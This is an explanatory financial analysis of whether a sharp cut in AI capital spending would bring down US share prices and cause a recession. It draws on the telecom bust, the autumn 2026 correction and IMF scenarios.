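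The more likely investors already think a cut is, the less the shares will fall when it happens. Suppose the supplier's shares are worth 100 if spending continues and 46 if it doesn't. Investors who see a 25% chance of a cut will pay about 86.50 and lose 47% if it happens. If they see a 50% chance, they will pay 73 and lose 37%. They would gain 37% if the cut never came, which is why share prices can jump on ordinary results when investors have grown pessimistic.

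Investors can also sell well before spending falls. Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028. But she expects most of the decline in share prices to come in 2027 (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She thinks the index will end that year 12% below its early November level and 17% below its October peak.

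She reasons that AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending, which she considers possible but unlikely. Her forecast supports the headline's claim better than anything Eisman said on 27 November, because it links a cut at the bottom of his range to a full correction. But Redwood thinks capex will stay fairly high after the fall, since the hyperscalers must replace old equipment and none of them wants to drop out of the race.

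### The 30% estimate of October 2026

A much larger figure was circulating before Eisman spoke. 24/7 Wall St.'s *An investment firm warns the S&P 500 faces a 30% drop* (2026) relayed a one-line post of 24 October by Kalshi, a prediction market, which said the index could fall by 30% if AI shares "go bust". Neither the article nor the post named the firm. It was almost certainly TS Lombard, although that company sells economic research and is not an investment firm in the usual sense. Perkins had published a scenario with the same 30% fall two days before the post.

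The other candidate is the British investment bank Panmure Liberum. Its strategist Joachim Klement forecast in early October that the index would fall 36%, to 5,000, by the end of 2027 (卞, 2026, *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？*). He argued that the hyperscalers had almost used up their free cash flow and that their borrowing costs were rising fast. The percentage doesn't match Kalshi's post. Klement had predicted a rise to 8,300 as recently as mid-September.

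Perkins assumes that technology shares make up 40% of the US market and fall by 40%, while all other shares fall by 20%. Those assumptions give a loss of 28% across the whole market (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20), which he evidently rounded up. He puts the loss at about $20 trillion.

Technology shares account for 16 percentage points of the estimated 28-point fall in the index. The other 12 come from banks, retailers, drug companies and other businesses, so the estimate depends heavily on how far losses would spread beyond technology. Perkins expects a mild recession, which would hurt these companies' profits, but he also expects the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, which would help them. Investors who sell AI shares might also buy other shares, as they did in October. If the rest of the market fell by 10% instead of 20%, the index would lose 22% instead of 28%.

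By his figures, the scenario would also cut technology's share of the market from 40% to 33%, its level before ChatGPT. This is a useful check on whether a 40% fall is plausible, but it gives little indication of how much profit the companies would lose.

The cut in Perkins's scenario is also far deeper than Eisman's. Perkins calculates that by early 2028 technology capex will have risen by about three percentage points of US GDP since 2023, and he assumes that the whole increase disappears. That is roughly $1 trillion a year, as much as the four largest spenders may invest in 2027. The two men's 30% figures appeared within five weeks of each other and are easy to confuse. Perkins's is a fall in share prices after most AI spending has stopped, while Eisman's is a cut in the spending itself.

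### Strong balance sheets

A common reply to such scenarios is that the biggest spenders can afford bad investments. Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to keep spending and, because their balance sheets are strong, to keep their access to financing. Even Perkins thinks they would survive a crash. In his scenario, most defaults come from neoclouds, independent AI labs and construction suppliers.

Eisman's estimate of losses on loans and bonds is small for a boom of this size. He expects AI-related debt to reach about $2.9 trillion by the end of 2027 and considers a quarter of it, $725 billion, at risk. If borrowers default on 35% of that $725 billion, and lenders recover between a quarter and a half of the defaulted debt, losses would be between $125 billion and $190 billion.

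Shareholders in the same scenario lose more than 100 times as much as lenders. A strong balance sheet protects lenders directly, but the value of shares depends on future profits. Microsoft could easily pay for every chip it has ordered from Nvidia and still decide not to order any more.

Strong balance sheets make a sudden stop in spending less likely, because a company with plenty of cash can keep building through a bad quarter. They could also make the eventual cut larger, because such a company can overbuild for years after lenders would have stopped funding a weaker one.

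The hyperscalers' debts are also larger than their balance sheets show. The joint venture that owns Meta's Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana borrowed $27 billion, and Meta backed the debt by agreeing to rent the site for 20 years. Because the contract consists of five four-year leases, only a small part of the obligation appears on Meta's balance sheet. Perkins estimates such hidden liabilities across the AI industry at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. In October Meta disclosed a total of about $825 billion in future spending commitments, and a measure of its credit risk rose to a record the next day, according to 东方财富网.

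The companies are also using up some of their financial strength. In the last week of October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and Microsoft borrowed $25 billion. Perkins expects AI companies to issue about $700 billion of bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from the hyperscalers. Microsoft and Alphabet could probably carry their part of this debt without much trouble, but some neoclouds already pay interest of up to 15%.

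Perkins calculates that US technology shares trade at about 30 times yearly profit, compared with 70 to 75 times at the height of the dot-com boom, which leaves less room for multiples to fall. But much of today's profit comes from the capital spending that might be cut. If a supplier's profit fell by 42% and its share price didn't move, its multiple would rise from 30 to 52.

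## Share prices after the telecom boom and in autumn 2026

American telecom companies cut their capital spending roughly in half after 2000, and the S&P 500 lost almost half its value over roughly the same period. In October and November 2026, the index entered a correction while AI capital spending was still rising. These are the closest real cases to the headline's scenario of a spending cut that brings down share prices, but neither matches it exactly.

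### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to keep multiplying. Their capital spending peaked in 2000 at roughly $110 billion to $120 billion, depending on which companies one counts. Spending fell slightly in 2001, dropped by about a third in 2002, and by 2003 was around half its peak. Total business investment in computers, software and communications equipment fell much less, by roughly 10% to 15% between 2000 and 2002. The top of Eisman's range, 30%, lies between these two declines.

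Cisco, which makes the routers that direct internet traffic, was the Nvidia of the telecom boom. Its shares closed at a record $80.06 on 27 March 2000, three days after the S&P 500 peaked. They ended the year at $38.25, down 52%, although Cisco's sales had not yet fallen. Revenue reached a record $6.75 billion in the quarter to January 2001, up 55% from a year earlier, then fell 30% to $4.73 billion in the following quarter.

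Cisco had ordered parts for sales growth that didn't happen, and in spring 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of them. Little of the slowdown was visible in its annual figures, because the first half of the year had been so strong. Revenue for the financial year to July 2001 was still 18% higher than the year before.

An investor who waited for Cisco's sales to fall before selling had already lost half the money. Buying when sales stopped falling didn't work either. Quarterly revenue reached its low of $4.30 billion in the quarter to July 2001, when the shares were at about $19. Revenue then grew slowly, but the shares fell by more than half, to $8.60 in October 2002, 89% below their peak. The shares did not close above their 2000 record until December 2025.

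The S&P 500 fell later than Cisco did. It closed at 1,527 on 24 March 2000 and reached its low of 777 on 9 October 2002, with about 28% of that fall coming in 2000. The rest came over the next two years, while telecom capex was falling, but those years also included a recession, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecom company WorldCom. Nobody can say precisely how much of the fall came from the cut in spending. The Nasdaq Composite, which had a much larger share of technology companies, behaved more like Cisco. It had halved by the end of 2000 and lost 78% in all.

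At first, investors moved their money into other shares instead of withdrawing it from the market, much as they sold AI shares and bought others in October 2026. Including dividends, an equal-weighted version of the S&P 500 gained almost 10% in 2000, while the standard index lost 9%. But the equal-weighted version lost 18% in 2002.

Technology shares made up about a third of the index at the peak and then fell by about 80%, which accounts for roughly 27 of the 49 percentage points the index lost. The rest of the index must therefore have fallen by about a third on average. In Perkins's scenario for an AI crash, other shares fall by only 20%, less than they did after 2000.

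### The 47.5% loss and the 6.6 years

Phillips says an investor who reinvested every dividend in the fund took 6.6 years to recover from the 47.5% loss. Both figures are consistent with the index's history. The index fell 49.1%, and dividends of a little over 1% a year for two and a half years reduce that loss to about 47.5%. A recovery 6.6 years after March 2000 would fall in late October 2006, when the index was still about 10% below its old peak. Dividends of 1.6% a year would have closed that gap. Without dividends, the recovery took until 30 May 2007, a little over seven years.

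The 6.6 years are counted from the peak and not adjusted for inflation. An investor who bought at the low waited only four years to see the old high again. Consumer prices rose by about 18% between March 2000 and October 2006, so the money in a fund that had recovered in dollars would still buy about 15% less than before.

The calculation also assumes that the owner withdraws nothing, but Phillips's retired 63-year-old would presumably be living off his fund. His $800,000 would have shrunk to $420,000 even without withdrawals, and he would have missed the recovery on any shares he sold near the low to pay his bills.

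### Valuations, profits and debt

Share prices were much higher in relation to profits in 2000 than at the peak of October 2026.

| | March 2000 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, as a multiple of yearly earnings | 27 | 19 |
| Leading supplier, as a multiple of yearly profit | about 200 (Cisco) | about 23 (Nvidia) |
| Yield on 10-year US government bonds | about 6.2% | about 5.3% |

The index's 2000 multiple uses that year's earnings, while its 2026 multiple uses the 2027 earnings implied by Goldman's forecasts. Nvidia's multiple uses four times its latest quarterly profit. Perkins's multiples for technology shares support the same conclusion.

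Bonds also compared better with shares in 2000 than in October 2026. In March 2000, $100 invested in the index bought $3.70 of yearly profit, while $100 in a government bond paid $6.20 a year. In October 2026, $100 invested in the index bought about $5.30 of yearly profit, and a government bond paid about as much.

A lower starting multiple matters because falling multiples accounted for most of the drop in share prices after 2000. Excluding one-off charges, the companies in the index earned about $56 per share in 2000 and $46 in 2002, a fall of 18%. Over the same period the multiple fell 38%, from 27 to 17. If earnings were 18% below the 2027 forecast and the multiple again fell to 17, the index would be about 26% below its October peak. That would be a bear market about half as deep as the one that followed the telecom boom.

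The comparison is weakest on profits. Earnings per share fell by 31% in 2001 alone, while today's profits have risen unusually fast. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) puts growth in the index's earnings per share at nearly 33% for the third quarter, after two quarters above 25%. Much of this growth comes from chipmakers that can charge high prices during a shortage, and those profits could disappear as quickly as they came. If they did, Nvidia's price-to-earnings multiple of 23 would turn out to have been much higher.

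The telecom companies failed because of debt. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom in July, and many smaller companies failed before them. When lenders lost confidence, these companies had no other business that could pay for construction. Microsoft and Alphabet have other businesses that can, so a loss of confidence would hurt them much less than the neoclouds and Oracle.

Even so, the Federal Reserve estimates that major AI companies have more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets, including data centre leases, energy contracts and financing guarantees (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia*). Seven of the companies are also expected to have more than $800 billion of ordinary debt by the end of the year. The Fed's figure is well above Perkins's $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, perhaps because it covers more kinds of contract.

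Suppliers financed their customers in 2000 too. Lucent, then one of the largest makers of telecom equipment, had promised customers up to about $8 billion in financing, or roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nvidia has committed about $150 billion to its customers, nearly a third of its yearly revenue at the latest pace. Nvidia could cover that with less than a year's profit, which Lucent could not have done.

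By 2002 most of the new fibre carried no traffic, while Amazon and Microsoft report that customers take up AI capacity almost as fast as it becomes available. That difference is probably the best reason to expect a milder outcome. But Cisco was short of parts for much of 2000, a few months before it had to write off parts.

### From 6 October to early December 2026

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reports, with Nvidia worth almost $6 trillion. Investors' doubts grew over the next month. Neocloud bonds fell, Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record after it reported a large cash shortfall, and Anthropic's results on 2 November showed slower growth and an operating loss.

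*A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, and that Texas and Georgia, two big states with incentives for data centres, elected governors who had promised to stop new construction. On 4 November the market had its best day in three months. The next day the Nasdaq entered a correction because investors feared a slower buildout, according to *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026).

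Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over a scandal about his private life that also raised national security questions. The S&P 500 lost only 0.4% the next day, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) reports a close 3.3% below the October peak. Nearly three quarters of the correction came in the following week.

Nvidia reported its results in the middle of that week. Revenue had risen 103% from a year earlier, and the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, up 12% from the quarter just ended, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). The shares still lost their early gain. On Friday 20 November they fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. The index lost 3.7% that day. Taiwan's stock market, which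 is heavily weighted toward chip suppliers, had its steepest weekly fall since 1997.

Shares of companies that depend on borrowing fell most. *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%，纳指抹去年内涨幅* (楚楚, 2026) reports that CoreWeave briefly fell below $40, its initial public offering price in March 2025. Oracle had fallen nearly 70% from its high, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s account of Eisman's podcast. That high may have come long before 6 October, so the figure isn't comparable with the indexes' losses.

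The yield on 10-year government bonds was lower on 20 November, at about 4.9%, than on 6 October, although press reports often blamed rising interest rates. But borrowing had become more expensive for riskier AI companies. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that SpaceX had to offer 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt. It quotes an analyst who took this as a sign that lenders were closing the "capital spigot" to companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate in December, which would make refinancing harder.

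| Close | S&P 500 | S&P 500 below 6 October | Nasdaq below 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| 18 November | 7,323.63 | 6.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 18.1% |
| 23 November | 7,237.17 | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| 2 December | 7,401.26 | 5.3% | 10.5% |

Eisman's figures are therefore correct. The index fell 11.6% and the Nasdaq 18.1% between the close on 6 October and the close on 20 November, for which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) gives the prices. A further fall of 2.4% would have put the Nasdaq in a bear market.

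A correction had already happened a week before Eisman's warning, although no hyperscaler had reported cutting spending by anything close to 30%. The four largest had left their 2026 plans almost unchanged in October, and Nvidia's forecast shows that its customers' orders were still growing in November. Investors were reacting to what they thought might happen to spending later, to AI companies' borrowing terms, and to the trouble at Nvidia.

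The fall was ordinary by historical standards. Veiga cites figures from the research firm CFRA for the 25 corrections since 1946 that did not become bear markets. On average, the index lost 14.1% in these corrections and took 130 days to reach its low. Another 14 declines became bear markets, with an average loss of 32%, so a little over a third of falls of at least 10% went on to reach 20%.

The market recovered much of the loss in the week to 27 November, its best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Based on the 2 December close given in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), the index had regained 54% of the points it had lost. It fell 1.5% two days later, when the report of OpenAI's stalled revenue appeared, which left it roughly 7% below its peak. Technology shares lost 3.8% that day and health care gained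 1.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

### Nvidia on 23 November

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, after President Trump urged it to. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, their largest daily gain since 2003, and the S&P 500 rose 4.73%, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia gained $952 billion in market value, more than twice the previous one-day record for any company, Duprey reports.

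Nvidia made up about 6% of the index that morning, so its 31.5% rise added about 1.9 percentage points (0.06 × 31.5), or two fifths of the index's gain. The rest of the index rose 3% on average and added the other 2.8 points. CoreWeave rose 22.3%. Associated Press also lists the power equipment maker GE Vernova, up 8.2%, and the construction machinery maker Caterpillar, up 7.2%. Investors were treating them all as one bet, which supports Eisman's decision to count such companies in his 60%, at least for a day like this.

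Nvidia accounted for much less of the index's fall than of its earlier rise. In the week to 20 November, Nvidia's shares lost 22.9%, which contributed about 1.6 percentage points to the index's 8.6% fall. Most of the fall came from other companies, although Huang's departure may have frightened investors into selling other AI shares.

The index rose almost 5% on 23 November after news about who would run a supplier, and nobody's spending plans changed that day. The hyperscalers' shares rose along with Nvidia's, with Alphabet up 6.3%, Meta 6.6% and Amazon 3.5%. After a cut in capex, those shares might well move in the opposite direction from Nvidia's, because the hyperscalers would keep the money that Nvidia lost. The day's rise therefore doesn't show that bad news about AI spending would lower the index by as much.

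Other factors contributed to the rise. Futures, which investors trade before the market opens, were already pointing to a gain before the board's announcement. Oracle rose 12.3% after saying it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract, which eased one of the main worries about debt. The market had just fallen for seven sessions in a row, so some investors were probably looking for a reason to buy.

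Trump's part in the decision further complicates this interpretation. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, connects it with the "Trump Put", the belief that the president will step in when share prices fall far enough. (A put is a contract that limits an investor's losses.) If investors concluded that the government would protect AI shares, they were paying for that protection as well as for Huang. He could do little to protect them if customers decided to buy fewer chips.

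Nvidia fell 5.86% on Tuesday, losing more than $230 billion, and closed below its price from before Huang's departure (Yildirim, 2026, *Jensen Huang Is No Longer the Trillion Dollar Man*). The shares swung this much in two days with no reported change in orders, so it is very hard to isolate the effect of any one piece of news.

### What two episodes can settle

Share prices can fall before spending does. Cisco's shares halved while its sales were still setting records, and in 2026 the whole index had a correction while AI capex was growing. An index investor who plans to sell once the hyperscalers report a cut is therefore likely to be late. A correction also does not require the 30% fall in spending in the headline, since fear of a slowdown and some trouble at one large supplier were enough to cause the one in 2026.

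The cases provide much less evidence of how far the index would fall after a cut of a given size. After 2000, telecom companies cut capex by far more than 30%, share prices started from much higher levels, and a recession began within a year of the market's peak. In 2026 there has been no cut. A 30% fall in AI capex in an otherwise healthy economy would test the headline, but no such episode has occurred.

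Share prices may already have partly reacted in the autumn correction. Analysts at Barclays, quoted by Associated Press, expect the industry's troubles to make the buildout "slower and more selective rather than derail it". If most investors now expect the same, a shortfall of 10% to 20% in 2027 would surprise few of them, though a 30% shortfall probably still would come as a surprise.

Because it ended so badly, the telecom bust is also easier to remember than smaller spending cuts that did no harm. In February 2023 Meta lowered its capex plan for the year by about 11%, from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, and its shares rose 23% the next day. Meta had also announced a $40 billion share repurchase and better sales than analysts expected, so the cut accounts for only part of that gain. Meta was also cutting alone, and the $4 billion it saved was too little to harm its suppliers much. If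 all the hyperscalers cut capex by 11% in 2027, their suppliers would lose roughly $100 billion of expected sales.

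## What a fall would do to the wider economy

A fall in AI spending would also affect people who own no shares. Eisman claimed in August that OpenAI's failure would immediately put the US economy into recession. He called OpenAI the "weak sister" of the two big labs and thought the danger could come "a year from now", Benzinga reports. Economists generally define a recession as a fall in output, jobs and incomes across most of the economy that lasts more than a few months.

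A fall in share prices could lead companies to invest less, households to spend less because their shares were worth less, and lenders to become more cautious, even toward borrowers with no connection to AI.

### AI investment and US growth

Investment has to rise to add to growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. If the four largest spenders increase their capex from $730 billion this year to $1 trillion in 2027, they add $270 billion of demand. If they spend $730 billion again, builders have as much work as before, but AI investment adds nothing to growth.

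Estimates of how much AI investment has contributed to growth differ widely. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose work Benzinga cites, found that investment categories closely tied to AI supplied 39% of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 28% for technology spending at the peak of the dot-com boom. The International Monetary Fund put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at about half a percentage point, according to 界面新闻's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元，成为增长重要驱动力* (2026). That is about a quarter of the year's growth, which was a little over 2%.

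The higher figure, 39%, is misleading because it includes spending on imported chips. GDP subtracts imports, so if a company spends $100 on a US data centre, including $65 on servers from abroad, US GDP rises by only $35. The 39% figure includes the full $100. It also includes some ordinary software and equipment that has little to do with AI. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued in early 2026 that after subtracting imports, AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

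That is probably a slight overstatement. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and its profit on them is part of US output even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. The calculations below assume that half of AI capex stays in the United States.

Eisman's own estimates of AI's share of economic growth have been on the high side. In October 2025 he said the economy was growing by less than half a percentage point outside AI, according to Fortune's *‘Big Short’ investor Steve Eisman warns the U.S. economy* (2025). Total growth was a little over 2%, so AI would account for more than three quarters of it. A figure of about half has also been attributed to him, which is defensible for 2026 before any deductions. The four companies' capital spending in the third quarter was $96 billion higher than a year earlier, which is $384 billion at a yearly rate, or 1.2% of a GDP of about $33 trillion. That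 is about half the 2.3% growth that the IMF expects this year, a forecast reported in Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). But if half the money goes on imports, the share drops to about a quarter, and it drops further because the companies build some data centres abroad and pay more for the same memory chips than they did last year.

Imports also reduce the harm to the US economy when AI spending falls. Chip orders are the easiest spending to cut, so foreign factories would lose business before American construction workers lost jobs. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier and Japan's were up by a fifth. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico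 and Thailand because they supply AI hardware. Relative to their size, those countries have more to lose from a cut in chip orders than the United States does.

### Household wealth

When share prices rise, people feel richer, so they save less and spend more. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, pointed out that this extra spending came before AI had made the economy much more productive (Financial Times, *AI investment boom shielding US from sharp slowdown, says IMF*). If share prices fall, the extra spending can disappear even though factories and offices can still produce as much as before.

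A widely cited estimate is that yearly spending changes by 3.2 cents for each dollar change in share wealth. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek reached it in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) by comparing US counties whose residents owned many shares with counties whose residents owned few. When the national market rose, businesses serving local customers, such as shops and restaurants, expanded their payrolls more in the counties where residents owned more shares. The economists used this difference in payrolls to estimate the difference in spending that caused it.

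By this estimate, a household with $800,000 in an index fund that loses 10%, or $80,000, spends about $2,560 less a year. For the whole country, the calculation goes as follows:

- US shares are worth about $71 trillion, so a 10% correction destroys $7.1 trillion.
- Foreigners own roughly a fifth of them, which leaves American households, directly or through pension funds, with a loss of about $5.7 trillion.
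- At 3.2 cents per dollar, they cut their spending by about $180 billion a year, or 0.55% of GDP.

When share prices fall, households cut their spending gradually over a year or two, and much of the cut never happens if prices recover in the meantime. The index regained about half its autumn loss within two weeks, so the correction of October and November probably had little effect on spending.

The market has also become much larger relative to the economy. US shares were worth 132% of GDP in 2001 and 226% in January 2026, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026). A 10% fall from the January 2026 level would therefore erase wealth equal to about 23% of GDP, compared with 13% in 2001.

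The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold, and their spending has supported growth while poorer families struggled. Webull reports that Eisman calls this a "K-shaped economy", in which some people's fortunes rise while others' fall. A crash would mainly hit the households that have been doing well. They can draw on savings to keep up their spending, which is one reason the 3.2-cent estimate might overstate the effect of a crash in AI shares.

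### Credit

A fall in AI share prices would make shareholders poorer, but losses on AI loans and bonds could also hurt the rest of the economy, because lenders who lose money may refuse other borrowers. UnHerd, a British opinion site, says big financial crises have generally resulted from too much debt, and suggests that AI borrowing could be today's version of the subprime mortgage.

The IMF has examined 14 circular AI deals since 2023. The deals combined stakes worth roughly $300 billion with $650 billion of debt, and the recipients promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return (Landymore, 2026, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*). If one of the recipients got into trouble, investors would expect less revenue and the debt in these deals would lose value. The IMF also worries about investors who borrow to buy AI shares. Someone who has borrowed half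 the purchase price loses 20% of their own money when the shares fall 10%, and a nervous lender can make them sell, which pushes the price down further.

A growing number of ordinary investors also hold AI debt. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She warns that a severe correction could spread through heavily indebted, interconnected companies, and that losses would reach other countries through foreign owners of AI assets.

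Lenders' expected losses on AI debt are small compared with those of the 2008 financial crisis. Eisman's estimates of AI debt and defaults imply losses of $125 billion to $190 billion, or 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP. In April 2009 the IMF expected losses of $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities, nearly a fifth of GDP at the time, although it later lowered the figure.

### Would it be a recession?

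The effects of the first two routes can be added together for three cases. In the mildest, the four companies spend 30% less in 2027 than planned and shares fall 10%. In the middle case, they spend 30% less in 2027 than in 2026 and shares fall 14%, as in the worse of the two index examples above. The most severe case uses the assumptions of TS Lombard's Dario Perkins that technology capital spending falls by $1 trillion and the market by 28%.

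| | Investment lost in the US | Household spending lost | Total, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below plan, shares down 10% | $150 billion | $180 billion | 1.0% |
| 30% below 2026, shares down 14% | $245 billion | $255 billion | 1.5% |
| Perkins's assumptions | $500 billion | $510 billion | 3.1% |

The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027. If the whole loss came that year, the economy would grow by 1.3% in the mildest case and 0.8% in the middle one, and shrink by 0.8% in the worst. These figures leave out tighter credit and the further losses when people who lose income spend less, such as an out-of-work electrician who eats out less often. If each lost dollar led to another 50 cents of losses, growth would be 0.8% in the mildest case and zero in the middle one, and the economy would shrink by more than 2% in the worst.

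Premise 5, that a 30% cut in capex and a market correction would cause a recession, therefore looks doubtful if the cut is from planned spending, but plausible if it is from this year's level. In that case, a fairly small additional shock, such as a jump in oil prices, would be enough to cause a recession.

OpenAI's failure could produce an outcome between the middle case and Perkins's. OpenAI's own spending, roughly $26 billion a quarter, is too small to cause a recession. It equals about 0.3% of annual GDP, and some of it goes abroad. Eisman's claim depends on the hyperscalers cutting capex in response and on investors selling all kinds of technology shares. In his August interview with David Lin, he said the whole technology sector would sell off if demand from businesses slowed, and OpenAI's failure would be a bigger shock than that.

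Those reactions make a recession quite possible if OpenAI fails, but the claim that it would be "immediate" is hard to defend. Builders would finish the data centres closest to opening, and households would take months to adjust their spending. The economy entered a recession a year after the dot-com peak in March 2000. Only a panic among lenders could cause one within weeks, because companies that could not renew their loans would stop paying staff and suppliers. Lenders would panic only if they saw OpenAI's collapse as evidence that many other borrowers were about to fail.

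The economist Gary Smith thinks a fall would have very little effect on the wider economy. Mind Matters' *If OpenAI fails, would the tech industry suffer?* reports his argument that OpenAI's failure would differ crucially from the 2008 banking crisis. OpenAI does not hold anyone's deposits or process their payments, so its customers could switch to a rival the same day. But ruling out a repeat of 2008 does not rule out a recession, because the US has had many recessions without a banking crisis, including the one in 2001.

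At the end of August, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a US recession by the end of 2027 at about 30%. Eisman was describing what would follow if OpenAI failed, so a trader could agree with him and still bet against a recession because they thought that failure unlikely.

### The IMF's AI-bust scenario

The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* tests its main forecast against several scenarios, including an AI bust. In that scenario, AI disappoints, or AI companies earn much less than investors expect, and confidence collapses. Companies cut investment in the United States, Asian exporters lose orders, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. Lower share prices then reduce consumption, as in the wealth calculation above.

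中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) puts the loss from an AI bust at 1.1% of world GDP by 2028, and 1.8% of US output. 凤凰网, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the bust would lower global growth in 2028 by as much as 1.3 percentage points. Neither account gives the size of the assumed cut in investment or fall in share prices, so they don't show how the scenario compares with a 30% cut.

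The 1.1% is how much less the world produces in 2028 than it would have without the bust, while the 1.3 points are the loss in one year's growth rate. If world output would have grown from 100 to 103 in 2028, a loss of 1.3 points means that it grows to only 101.7. If the bust had already reduced output in 2027, the gap in output at the end of 2028 would be larger than 1.3%, so it could not be 1.1%.

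Both figures can describe the same path only if world output in 2027 is about 0.2% higher than in the main forecast, perhaps because the boom lasts a little longer. Otherwise, "as much as 1.3" must refer to a harsher version or a different measure. The *World Economic Outlook* charts the effect of its scenarios on the level of GDP, so the 1.1% and 1.8% figures are safer to quote.

For the United States, 1.8% of output is about $600 billion a year, which is between the table's middle case and Perkins's. Without the bust, output would grow by a little over 4% across 2027 and 2028, so even with it the economy would be about 2.5% larger in 2028 than in 2026. That period could include a short recession, but it would be less severe than the one in 2008 and 2009.

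The rest of the world would lose about 1%. The IMF weights countries by their output, adjusted for local prices, which gives the United States about 15% of the total. Losses of that size abroad are plausible because growth has become concentrated in fewer economies. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), 32 economies account for 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in April, and the strongest performers include some closely tied to the AI hardware supply chain.

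This is one of the IMF's AI scenarios, and 凤凰网 reports that the IMF did not say which it considered most likely. It also published an optimistic one, in which AI raises productivity and keeps inflation under control. Its actual forecast is for world growth of 3.4% in 2027, which Kurtenbach notes already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. The IMF therefore expects decent growth alongside something like the measured slowdown Eisman hopes for.

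The IMF has become more pessimistic about the danger in the past year. In its October 2025 scenario, a moderate fall in AI shares combined with tighter credit took 0.4% off global growth. The new scenario takes 1.1% off output, but it covers a longer period and assumes a harsher bust, so the two figures are not directly comparable as measures of the economy's fragility.

All of this could happen even if AI succeeds as a technology. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* describes a case in which the productivity gains arrive but competition keeps AI companies' profit margins low. Investment could then fall and share prices could drop sharply, even as those companies' customers benefited from cheap AI.

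### A $20 trillion loss and a mild recession

Perkins expects only a mild recession after a $20 trillion fall in share values, even though that is about 60% of a year's US output. If Americans cut their spending by only 3.2 cents for each dollar they lose, their share of the loss would reduce spending by 1.55% of GDP.

He also assumes that defaults stay mostly within the AI industry and that the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates. Lower rates would make mortgages and business loans cheaper and limit the fall in share prices. These assumptions matter more than the $20 trillion. If the Fed could not cut rates, or if defaults spread to lenders that finance ordinary businesses, the same fall in share prices would produce a deeper recession.

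Imports would also soften the blow to the economy, though it is unclear how much weight Perkins gives them. His scenario removes capex worth 3% of GDP. If all of that had gone to American producers, the loss from investment alone would be larger than a normal year's growth. If half had gone abroad, the direct loss would be 1.5% of GDP.

Perkins's scenario may well be harsher than the IMF's, although it sounds milder. If the economy shrank by 0.5% in a year when it would otherwise have grown by 2.3%, output would end the year almost 3% below its expected level. In the IMF's scenario, the shortfall for the United States is 1.8% by 2028. Perkins's recession is "mild" relative to other recessions, while the IMF's figure is measured against an economy in which no bust occurs.

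### Interest rates and inflation

The Fed's ability to help the economy after a fall depends mainly on inflation. At the end of November, inflation was 3.7% and the Fed was raising interest rates. The IMF does not expect US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to return to 2% until the middle of 2028, according to Xinhua. If the Fed is still fighting inflation when stocks fall, it may wait longer before cutting rates.

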